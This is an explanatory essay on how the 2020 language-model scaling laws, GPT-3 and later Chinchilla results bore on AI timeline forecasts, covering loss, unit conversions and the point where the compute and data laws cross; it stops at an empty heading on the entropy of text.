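# The missing link between language-model loss and real-world capability in 2020 AI timeline forecasts

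## Loss, scaling laws and the steps from compute to a date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, such as being able to do most of the work that people now do for pay. Forecasters have based timelines on surveys of experts, comparisons between computers and the brain, and trends in computing power. In 2020, OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, gave them a new kind of evidence by publishing scaling laws. These are formulas that predict how accurately a language model will guess text, given the amount of computation used to train it. A few months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger than any in the original experiments, and its accuracy was close to what the formulas predicted.

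The scaling laws predict a model's loss, a score for how well it guesses the next piece of text. Nearly all timelines are about when AI could do things like write software, run experiments or replace an office worker. The formulas don't connect loss to any of these abilities, so forecasters who wanted to get a date from the scaling laws had to find that connection elsewhere. Some used estimates of how predictable English is, while others used how well people guess text, trends in test results, or the size of the brain.

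### How a prediction gets its score

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the paper with OpenAI's formulas, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In its data, a word averaged 1.4 tokens and a token about 4.3 characters. Training runs the model through billions of tokens in batches. After each batch, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the tokens that came next would have received slightly more probability.

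The score for one guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Averaging over a long text that the model did not train on gives the cross-entropy loss, or loss for short:

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Loss is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. In a simple example from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, a model that assigns probability 0.25 to every correct token has a loss equal to the logarithm of 4, which is 1.39 nats or exactly 2 bits. Its perplexity, e raised to the loss in nats, is 4. One can think of perplexity as the number of equally likely options at each step, though Raschka advises treating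 this as an intuition, because real uncertainty varies widely from one position to the next. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would do much worse, with a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8 nats.

Lascarides gives a worked example in *Language Models*, from a University of Edinburgh course, scoring the sentence "I spent three years before the mast" with a very simple model. The model counts pairs of neighbouring words in *Moby Dick* and estimates the chance of each word from the one before it, so the unit is the word instead of the token.

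| Word | Chance the model gave it | Cost in bits | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 in 123 | 6.94 | 4.81 |
| spent | 1 in 2,130 | 11.05 | 7.66 |
| three | 1 in 9 | 3.17 | 2.20 |
| years | 1 in 19 | 4.24 | 2.94 |
| before | 1 in 32 | 5.00 | 3.47 |
| the | 1 in 5.4 | 2.44 | 1.69 |
| mast | 1 in 344 | 8.42 | 5.84 |
| Total | | 41.27 | 28.60 |

Dividing the total by seven gives an average of 5.90 bits, or 4.09 nats, per word, which is a perplexity of about 60. "Spent" accounts for more than a quarter of the total. The total in bits also measures how compactly the sentence can be stored. An ideal compression scheme built on this model could store it in about 42 bits, compared with 168 in standard ASCII. A scheme built on a cruder model that uses only word frequencies would need about 77.

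It is impossible to tell whether 5.90 bits per word is good from the number alone, because some text is easier to predict than other text. Lascarides therefore allows comparisons only between models on the same text.

### From nats per token to bits per character

The 2020 scaling papers report loss in nats per token, while most estimates of how predictable English is come in bits per character. Converting takes two divisions, one by the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) to turn nats into bits, and one by the average length of a token:

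bits per character = nats per token ÷ (0.693 × characters per token)

At 4.3 characters per token, converting nats per token to bits per character means multiplying by 0.336, so a loss of 2 nats per token is about 0.67 bits per character. The total for the sentence about the mast is already in bits, so dividing 41.27 bits by 35 characters, including spaces, gives 1.18 bits per character.

Token length strongly affects the result. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a paper on a contest for compact language models, gives the same formula with bytes in place of characters (in plain English text, a character is nearly always one byte). It compares two tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. One has a vocabulary of 1,024 and produces tokens of about 2.4 bytes, and the other has a vocabulary of 8,192 and produces tokens of about 3.7 bytes. A loss of 2 nats per token would be 1.20 bits per byte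 with the smaller vocabulary and 0.78 with the larger one.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer. *Parameter Golf* takes the usual view that it does not. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared untrained models that gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability. These models would all tie if bits per byte were neutral, but on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scores best. They also found that bits per byte was only weakly related to test scores among trained models that differed mainly in their tokenizer.

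This objection matters when someone ranks two models with different tokenizers, but it matters little for the 2020 forecasts. GPT-3 used the same tokenization as the models in the original scaling experiments, so their losses can be compared directly. Comparing a model with the predictability of English also remains valid because, as Schaeffer and Koyejo confirm, bits per byte still reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

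### The three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary and word positions. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the loss fell along nearly straight lines. Such lines represent power laws, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor.

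Each factor that can limit a model has its own scaling law. Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days (PF-days). One PF-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Limiting factor | Loss in nats per token | Effect of ten times more | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | loss × 0.84 | about 9,100 times |
| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | loss × 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
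| Compute (C) | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | loss × 0.89 | about 1 million times |

Each law holds only when the other factors do not limit the loss. The parameter law assumes plenty of data and training until the loss stops improving. The data law assumes a large model and training that stops once the loss on unseen text no longer falls. The compute law matters most for timelines, because money buys compute, and it assumes that the developer uses the compute budget optimally. According to the 2020 fits, that meant putting most of any increase into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model about five times larger on about twice the data, and stop well before the loss levelled off.

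The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, the parameter law over six and the data law over a little more than two. Changing a network's depth and width hardly affected the loss as long as the parameter count stayed the same. The loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, fell along with the loss on web pages, and the gap between them stayed nearly constant. But Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory to explain these results, and they conceded that without one it is hard to know where the laws can be trusted.

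The large constants in the formulas, such as 8.8 × 10¹³, depend on the tokenizer and have no meaning in themselves. Changing the tokenizer should rescale every loss by about the same factor and leave the exponents unchanged. The increase in compute that halves the loss is therefore the same whether loss is measured in nats per token or bits per character.

### GPT-3 and the price of halving the loss

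*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments to the parameters. GPT-3's training therefore took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations (6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion), or 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

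The January formula, applied to 3,640 PF-days, gives a loss of 1.76 nats per token. For comparison there is a curve fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller siblings. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, list it as (C / 3.47 × 10⁸)^−0.048, which multiplies out to

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

and yields 1.73 nats per token at GPT-3's compute. That is a perplexity of 5.6, or 0.58 bits per character. The two figures differ by less than 2 per cent. Some of that closeness is probably luck, because GPT-3's training mixture was not the same as WebText2, and because 1.73 is a point on a fitted curve and not a reading taken from the largest model. Still, the extrapolation had passed a real test. Brown and colleagues reported that the trend continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law".

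*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model, provides a rough check on the conversion. It lists GPT-3's measured loss as 0.624 bits per byte on OpenWebText2, a public collection of web pages similar to WebText2. This is about 8 per cent above the 0.58 from the formula, which is a reasonable difference for a different set of pages. In the same comparison, GPT-3's loss is 0.80 on a collection of books and 1.37 on mathematics problems, so a figure for its loss means little unless the text is specified.

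In the Gopher results, models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters approximately followed a power law on several bodies of text, but Gopher itself, with 280 billion, was noticeably off the trend on many of them. The paper offers two possible explanations: Gopher had too little training for its size, or the trend bends at that scale. Forecasters in mid-2020 had seen only cases where the trend held.

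If the loss falls as C^−α, where C is compute, halving GPT-3's loss from 1.73 to about 0.87 nats per token requires multiplying the compute by 2^(1/α). The January exponent of 0.050 gives a factor of 2²⁰, or 1.05 million. GPT-3's exponent of 0.048 gives 2^20.8, or 1.87 million, so a difference of 0.002 in the exponent nearly doubles the compute required. With these exponents, the training run would need between 3.8 and 6.8 billion PF-days, which is 3 to 6 × 10²⁹ operations. Kaplan and colleagues also derived the compute exponent indirectly, from the way the loss falls during training, and got 0.054, which would reduce the factor to about 375,000.

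Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) restates this relationship by defining accuracy as one divided by the loss, which means the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Forethought considers this scaling poor but predictable. On GPT-3's curve, for example, ten times the compute lowers the loss from 1.73 to 1.55, and a thousand times lowers it to 1.24.

All of these projections assume that the straight line continues. It cannot continue forever, because no predictor can push the loss below the randomness of the text. The January 2020 scaling laws for compute and data also contradict each other at around 10,000 PF-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute.

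Forethought estimates that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2. Under the compute law, that increase lowers the loss by less than a fifth. Yet GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, translate, and do simple arithmetic, to a degree that surprised many people who knew GPT-2 well. A forecaster who knew in advance how far the loss would fall would not have known that the model would gain these abilities.

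### From a date to an economic effect

A timeline built on scaling laws has to go through all of the following:

date → affordable compute → loss → tasks → economic effect

To forecast AI's effects by a given date, a forecaster estimates how much compute a developer could afford by then, what loss that compute would reach, which tasks a model with that loss could do, and how that would change the economy. Someone who asks "when will AI do most paid work?" takes these steps in reverse. They decide which tasks AI would have to do, choose a threshold loss at which a model could do them, convert that loss into compute, and estimate the year when a developer could pay for it.

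**Date to compute.** This step could be based on measurements, but only of past growth. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* had found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Halving the loss takes between 20 and 21 doublings, so at that rate it would happen just under six years after GPT-3. But the growth was already slowing. A forum note, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling of the largest run between 2018 and 2021, where the OpenAI trend implied about ten. GPT-3 used only about twice the estimated compute of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind had presented in 2017. At one doubling every three years, halving the loss would take about sixty years.

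Later growth fell between these two speeds. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that compute grows about fourfold per year. At that rate, the same million-fold increase takes ten years. Epoch also estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, and the two together shorten the wait to less than six years. Even in this step, the most ordinary one in the chain, the waiting time could vary by a factor of ten, depending on how much companies chose to spend.

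The step from compute to loss had the best evidence. Forecasters had a formula that fit the data over eight orders of magnitude of compute and had been extrapolated successfully over two more. It was still uncertain how far the trend would continue, and whether the 2020 recipe for dividing compute between model size and data was right.

There was little evidence linking loss to task performance, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this. Kaplan and colleagues ended their paper by calling for research into whether a falling loss leads to better performance on language tasks, and observed that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". They compared this to economic growth, where the smooth curve of total output doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

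The first substantial data came from GPT-3. Brown and colleagues tested eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on more than two dozen sets of language tasks, and scores on most of them rose fairly smoothly with model size. They wrote that loss "correlates well with many downstream tasks", meaning tests other than next-token prediction. Lukas Finnveden soon used these results in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* to fit test accuracy directly against loss.

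The few measurements linking loss to capability all came from one family of models and from short tests with fixed answers. Nobody had measured the loss at which a model could do a week of a programmer's work, because no model could come close to doing that.

Results from image models gave a reason not to assume that capability improves in proportion to the fall in loss. Henighan and colleagues trained models to predict the pixels of images, then adapted them to classify images. Classification kept improving with model size even after the prediction loss had nearly stopped falling. A small further drop in loss may therefore bring a considerable gain in useful ability.

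Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, a modest disagreement about the threshold loss becomes a large one about compute. Suppose two forecasters accept the same scaling law, but one thinks a certain ability appears at 1.4 nats per token and the other at 1.0. The second needs roughly 800 to 1,100 times as much compute as the first, depending on which of the two exponents they use. Their dates would be about five years apart if compute grew fourfold a year, and about thirty years apart at the slower growth of 2018 to 2021. The loss data of 2020 could not settle which of them was right. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in response to GPT-3 and enthusiastic about scaling, acknowledged this problem. It estimated that the recent leaps were not even halfway in terms of loss, "never mind what real-world capabilities each additional decrement translates into", and asked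 how anyone could predict what emerges when.

**Tasks to economic effect.** Forecasters had no measurements of language models for this last step. GPT-3 reached outside users only after the paper appeared, so no record existed of what firms would pay for such a system, which jobs it would change, or how much checking its output would need. A forecaster could borrow from the history of earlier technologies, or define the target so broadly ("can do any task a remote worker can do") that the economic effect followed almost by definition. The second option was popular, but it moved the difficulty back to estimating the threshold loss. Economic value also need not rise gradually with capability. A model that gets most steps of a job right may be worth little if a person has to redo the rest, and a slightly better one may be worth a salary. Forethought similarly argues that even if technical measures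 of quality rise very slowly with compute, financial returns could rise fast enough for each generation of models to pay for the next.

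## The point where the two loss curves intersect

The 2020 scaling laws contradict each other at large compute budgets, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out. Their compute law gives the loss a developer can reach by using a compute budget well, and their data law gives the lowest loss any model can reach on a given amount of text. Beyond about 10,000 PF-days, the compute law predicts a loss below the data law's minimum, which is impossible. GPT-3, published four months after the scaling laws, used more than a third of that compute. Anyone who wanted to extend the loss curve towards human-level AI therefore had to decide whether the trend would soon stop.

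### Why the two laws collide

The contradiction starts with how little text the 2020 recipe uses. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size, N, grows as C^0.73, where C is the compute budget. At six operations per parameter per token, a developer who has chosen the budget and the model size has no choice left about the number of tokens. C here means the least compute that can reach a given loss, which requires small batches and a slow run. At the batch size that Kaplan and colleagues considered a good compromise between speed and cost, a run takes about twice as much. If the model sees each token once, the amount of text is

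D = 2C / 6N ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26 tokens

with C in PF-days in the last expression. Ten times the compute buys only 1.8 times as much text. The run cannot use more distinct text than this, because showing the model an old token costs as much as showing it a new one.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the loss falls faster with extra data than with the same relative increase in parameters. Kaplan and colleagues still favoured large models because a big model reaches a given loss after less text than a small one. The way to reach that loss with the least compute is to train a big model and stop while its loss is still about 10 per cent above where it would eventually settle.

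But a developer who follows the recipe, increasing training text as C^0.26, will eventually have too little to avoid overfitting, even without repeating any text. Overfitting occurs when a model learns quirks of its training text that do not carry over to other text. In separate experiments, Kaplan and colleagues found that the amount of text a model needs to avoid this grows as N^0.74, which is C^0.54 for models of the recommended size.

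Under the data law, the best achievable loss falls as D^−0.095. Since D grows only as C^0.26, this loss falls as about C^−0.025. Under the compute law, the loss falls as C^−0.050, twice as fast. On logarithmic axes these are two straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross.

The table below shows the two lines approaching each other. It uses the formula for text from the January paper's appendix, 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27, which differs slightly from the one above.

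| Compute (PF-days) | Text used (billion tokens) | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss the data law allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 183 | 1.76 | 1.72 |
| 10,000 | 240 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 834 | 1.33 | 1.49 |

At a million PF-days of compute, the compute law gives a loss of 1.33 nats per token, but the data law gives 1.49 as the lowest loss any model could reach with the amount of text used in training. At least one of the laws must therefore fail at or before that level of compute.

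### The published point and what it might mean

Kaplan and colleagues put the intersection at about 10⁴ PF-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, depending on the exact exponents. In January 2020 the intersection seemed remote, since their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. By May, GPT-3 had reached 36 per cent of the compute, 30 per cent of the tokens and 17 per cent of the parameters of those values.

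The cautious interpretation was that the laws break down at or before this point. Kaplan and colleagues also offered a bolder conjecture. If models cannot grow past a trillion parameters without needing data on a quite different scale, perhaps by then they have extracted all the reliable information in text. The intersection would then mark the best performance a transformer language model can reach, and 1.7 nats per token would be a rough estimate of the entropy of text.

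A timeline depends heavily on whether the forecaster accepts the conjecture. GPT-3's fitted loss was 1.73, so a forecaster who accepted 1.7 as the minimum would have expected at most 0.03 nats of further improvement. On that view, no amount of compute would bring a model trained on text to a threshold loss of 1.4 or 1.0. A forecaster who rejected the conjecture could extrapolate the compute law to both thresholds.

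Even a forecaster who accepted the intersection as a limit on loss could not conclude that abilities would stop improving there. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every passage a model reads. This would raise every model's loss by the same amount, and the distance from this noise floor would then be the informative measure. They suggested that a small reduction in that distance could bring a large gain in quality.

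### How far the point moves

Where the lines cross depends on the difference between two small exponents, 0.050 and about 0.025. The lines converge so slowly that a small error in the height of either one shifts the crossing a long way. Raising one line by 1 per cent relative to the other changes the compute at the crossing by a factor of about 1.5.

The January paper contains an example of this sensitivity. The published crossing, at about 10⁴ PF-days and a loss of 1.7, follows from the formula in the appendix. The formula in the derivation, 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26, puts the crossing near 10⁵ PF-days, at a loss of 1.5. The appendix formula agrees better with the rest of the paper, because putting the paper's figures for the best model size into D = 2C / 6N gives a coefficient of 2.2 × 10¹⁰, not 4 × 10¹⁰. Doubling the text lowers the data limit by only 6 per cent, but reaching it under the compute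 law then takes about 15 times as much compute. The slightly smaller exponent, 0.26 instead of 0.27, offsets part of that increase.

Other numbers in the two OpenAI papers move the crossing further. The GPT-3 compute law from Henighan and colleagues roughly halves the compute at which the curves cross. Kaplan and colleagues also give a second version of the data law, obtained by fitting model size and data together. Its exponent is 0.103 instead of 0.095, and its constant is 1.8 × 10¹³ instead of 5.4 × 10¹³. They describe these values as only very slightly different from the first version's. Solving for the crossing with these values gives the following results.

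| Compute law | Text used (tokens) | Exponent of the data law | Crossing (PF-days) | Loss at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27 | 0.095 | 5,700 | 1.70 |
| January 2020 | 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27 | 0.095 | 11,000 | 1.67 |
| January 2020 | 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26 | 0.095 | 107,000 | 1.49 |
| January 2020 | 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27 | 0.103 | 263,000 | 1.42 |
| January 2020 | 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26 | 0.103 | 3.3 million | 1.26 |

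The highest value is more than 500 times the lowest, and the last two rows are well outside the stated factor of ten. Depending on the value used, GPT-3 had covered anywhere from about a thousandth to nearly two-thirds of the way to the crossing. The published amount of text is also hard to reconcile with the other published values. The appendix formula gives about 250 billion tokens at the crossing, while the data law gives a loss of 1.46 for a trillion tokens, not 1.7. The four numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and on a logarithmic scale an order of magnitude in compute is about half the distance between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

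Under the conjecture, the loss at the crossing is the entropy of text, but that loss ranges from 1.26 to 1.70 nats per token. By the compute law, reaching the lower value takes several hundred times more compute than reaching the higher one. The crossing was therefore a poor way to measure entropy, even if the idea behind the conjecture was right.

### Learning curves that merge with the data limit

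In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues returned to the problem with models of images measuring 8 or 16 pixels on each side. They plotted learning curves, which show how a model's loss falls as it processes more training data, next to the line for the data law. Every curve stayed above the line, but the curves of larger models came closer to it. Larger models learned more from each example, approaching the limit marked by the line.

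A model that has learned nearly everything from an example the first time has little to gain from seeing it again or from being larger. Henighan and colleagues therefore proposed that learning curves eventually merge with the data limit, which would resolve the contradiction. The compute curve would bend near the crossing and then follow the slower data law. The best division of compute would also change, with more of each increase going to data. They presented this as a plausible but untested hypothesis, and showed that changing the exponent for the best model size by 5 per cent greatly shifted the projected crossing.

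Their image results also weaken the link between the crossing and entropy. The image curves level off clearly enough to estimate the irreducible loss. Henighan and colleagues subtracted that estimate before drawing the graph, and the lines for compute and data still crossed. A crossing can therefore occur while models still have reducible loss to remove, in which case it reflects a shortage of data rather than the end of what there is to learn. The researchers did not try to estimate the entropy of language, because even GPT-3's losses had not levelled off.

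A blogger who had already drawn attention to the contradiction explained the hypothesis by comparing training to quarrying, with the data as the quarry and the model as the machine that extracts the stone. When the machine is wasteful, building a better one is the most efficient way to get more stone, so the 2020 recipe put most new compute into larger models. But no machine can extract more stone than the quarry holds. Once a model gets nearly everything from the data on the first pass, it comes within 10 per cent of its final loss by the end of that pass, and the rule of stopping at 10 per cent above that loss no longer makes sense. After that, only more data helps.

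GPT-3 seemed to be close to the intersection. Henighan and colleagues had plotted its learning curve beside an approximate data limit, and the blogger took the small gap between them as a sign that the switch to data was due. For GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, the data law gives 1.64 nats per token, and the fitted loss of 1.73 is about 6 per cent higher. The comparison is rough, because the data law came from models trained on slightly different text, in passages half as long. An error of 2 or 3 per cent would be a large part of the gap.

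The blogger then asked where the extra text would come from. GPT-3's largest source was a selection of 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the blogger treated this as close to all the text in the world. If so, developers could not increase the data by many orders of magnitude, and scaling on text alone would stop being worthwhile not far beyond GPT-3. A noticeably smarter successor would also have to learn from images or other media. A commenter objected that specialised collections such as the code-sharing site GitHub are far more varied than their subject suggests, since they include arguments, bug reports and political organising, and could do much the same job as more web pages. The blogger replied that general web pages are already broad, while someone has to find and prepare each specialised collection.

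### What Chinchilla found

The expected switch to data came in March 2022, but it came with evidence that developers should have been using more data all along. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, to find the best way to divide a compute budget. They used three methods:

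- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time, and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and located the size with the lowest loss.
- They fitted one formula to all the final losses, with a constant for the irreducible loss, a term that shrinks with model size and a term that shrinks with data.

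| Method | Growth of the best model size | Growth of the best amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Training lengths | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Single formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

With ten times the compute, a developer should roughly triple both model size and training text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that when the loss responds to size and data with nearly equal exponents, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale and is about 20. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter, and the published intersection point has one.

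Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, though some test passages may have appeared in Chinchilla's larger training set. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent, compared with 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3.

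According to the single formula, Gopher did worse than Chinchilla because it was trained on too little text. With the values Hoffmann and colleagues published, Gopher's reducible loss is about 0.27 nats per token, of which 0.05 comes from its limited size and 0.22 from its limited text. Chinchilla's is about 0.23, with 0.09 from size and 0.14 from text. Henighan and colleagues' hypothesis would also suggest that a model so near the crossing would be short of data.

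But the hypothesis also implied that the older rule was right for smaller models and that the best division of compute between model size and data would change near 10⁴ PF-days. In their fixed-budget experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow nearly equally between 0.07 and 35 PF-days, far below any estimate of the crossing, so there was no switch at that point. Henighan and colleagues, and the blogger after them, were right that developers needed more data, but they attributed this to a change in the rule at the crossing, when the original rule had been wrong for smaller models too.

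The new allocation almost removes the contradiction. If text grows as C^0.50, the loss under the January data law can fall as C^−0.0475, nearly as fast as the compute law's C^−0.050. The lines are then so close to parallel that they cross at around 10³⁸ PF-days, and with the other version of the data law they never cross. The exact number is not meaningful because these figures combine studies that used different text and tokenizers, but they show that the crossing depended on the assumption that developers would add text very slowly.

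The allocation result has held up fairly well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that examined the single formula, notes that other groups also found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. It cites one study in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters depended on the quality of the text and was lower for better text. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at large budgets, so their rule may still recommend models that are too big.

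### Why the 2020 recipe favoured size

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate, which controls how much training changes the parameters after each batch. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for all their models, so the loss they measured partway through a long run was higher than a short run with its own schedule would have reached. This made training on little text look less effective than it was and, according to Hoffmann and colleagues, contributed to Kaplan and colleagues' preference for large models.

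Later work found a more important cause in how the 2020 study counted parameters. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, started from Kaplan and colleagues' omission of the embedding parameters, which store the vocabulary and word positions. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but it does in a small one. In Hoffmann and colleagues' family of models, embeddings make up less than 5 per cent of all parameters in a model with a billion non-embedding parameters, half in one with ten million, and more than 80 per cent in one with one million. Many models in the 2020 study were so small that the count missed most of their parameters.

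Omitting embedding parameters inflates the exponent for small models. In the smallest models, embeddings make up most of the parameters, so multiplying the other parameters by eight only about doubles the total. If the loss depends on the total, a modest improvement seems to require a huge increase in the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues counted, and the best size by their count grows faster with compute than the best total size does. Using values from a later refit of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Pearce and Song calculated that the exponent for the best model size is 0.51 for large models but rises to about 0.76 where embeddings dominate.

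They then used the same formula to generate artificial training curves over the 2020 range of model sizes, leaving out embedding parameters. A power law fitted to these curves had an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' original values. Both are close to Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 figure of 0.73, even though the formula recommends nearly equal growth in model size and data.

A small experiment supported the calculation. Pearce and Song trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters on a collection of books, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' learning-rate schedule to Hoffmann and colleagues' made much less difference, and it raised the exponent slightly instead of lowering it.

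Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took the opposite approach and repeated the 2020 study on two sets of web text. They reproduced its result, then removed three causes of the discrepancy. The first was that the 2020 compute count omitted the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for each token in the vocabulary. The second was that the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, was too long for small models and made them look inefficient. The third was that the best optimiser settings change with model size. After correcting all three, they obtained very nearly the Chinchilla result. They also found that this result did not depend on carefully lowering the learning rate at the end of training, so both studies found that Hoffmann and colleagues'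 explanation was not the main one.

Pearce and Song's analysis also affects the compute law. Kaplan and colleagues' law has no constant for the irreducible loss. However, a pure power law fits losses from a formula with such a constant quite well if the models are small and embeddings are not counted. Pearce and Song's fit gave an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, roughly in line with the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had found at a fixed batch size. The straight line of 2020 may therefore have been part of a curve that flattens later. If so, both lines were unreliable where they crossed, because the compute law predicted too low a loss for large budgets and the data law was applied to the amount of text the recipe prescribed, which was too small.

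### Training runs beyond 10,000 PF-days

Developers passed the compute at the published intersection within about two years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations (about 29,000 PF-days) for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. Developers now rarely publish their compute, so the later figures in this table are estimates by Epoch AI, which describes its Gemini 1.0 Ultra figure as low-precision and its Claude Opus 4 figure as speculative.

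| Model | Training compute (operations) | PF-days | Multiple of 10⁴ PF-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 3,640 | 0.36 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 6,700 | 0.67 |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5 × 10²⁵ | 580,000 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 million | 170 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.8 million | 580 |

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It describes the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, as the largest known. Grok 4's training compute exceeds even the largest compute figure for the crossing in the earlier table, 3.3 million PF-days. The comparison is inexact because recent totals include reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, while the 2020 scaling laws cover only learning to predict text.

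The claim that transformers reach their best performance at the intersection has not held up. If it were true, nearly all of the compute in the lower half of the table would have done nothing to improve text prediction. Compute totals alone cannot rule that out, since developers could in principle have gained everything from better data and reinforcement learning. The stronger evidence against the claim is that the crossing came from a training recipe that used too little text, and it disappears when the recipe is corrected. Kaplan and colleagues were right in their more cautious statement that their laws must break down at or before the crossing.

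Without the crossing, the reason for estimating the entropy at 1.7 nats per token is gone, although the estimate could still be correct. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has a similar irreducible loss, 1.69, but this doesn't confirm the estimate, because the formula applies to different text, split into tokens differently.

The worry about running out of text also lasted longer than the argument that produced it. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than three times the amount that the blogger had considered close to everything available. But growing parameters and data equally requires much more text than the 2020 recipe did. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters, the size at the published crossing, should train on 21 trillion tokens and use about 1.5 million PF-days. With Grok 4's compute, equal growth would require about 42 trillion tokens,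 compared with less than 2 trillion under the 2020 recipe.

The growth of text-prediction training runs eventually paused, but not where the conjecture had predicted. By then, the largest runs had passed the published crossing by a factor of more than a hundred. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Continuing the pattern would have required about 10²⁷ operations, or 12 million PF-days, for GPT-5 in 2025, and OpenAI did not do this. Its earlier GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI considers comparable in scale to Claude Opus 4, had disappointed many users. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. The complaint was about the model's capabilities rather than a loss that had stopped falling.

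## Estimates of the entropy of human text

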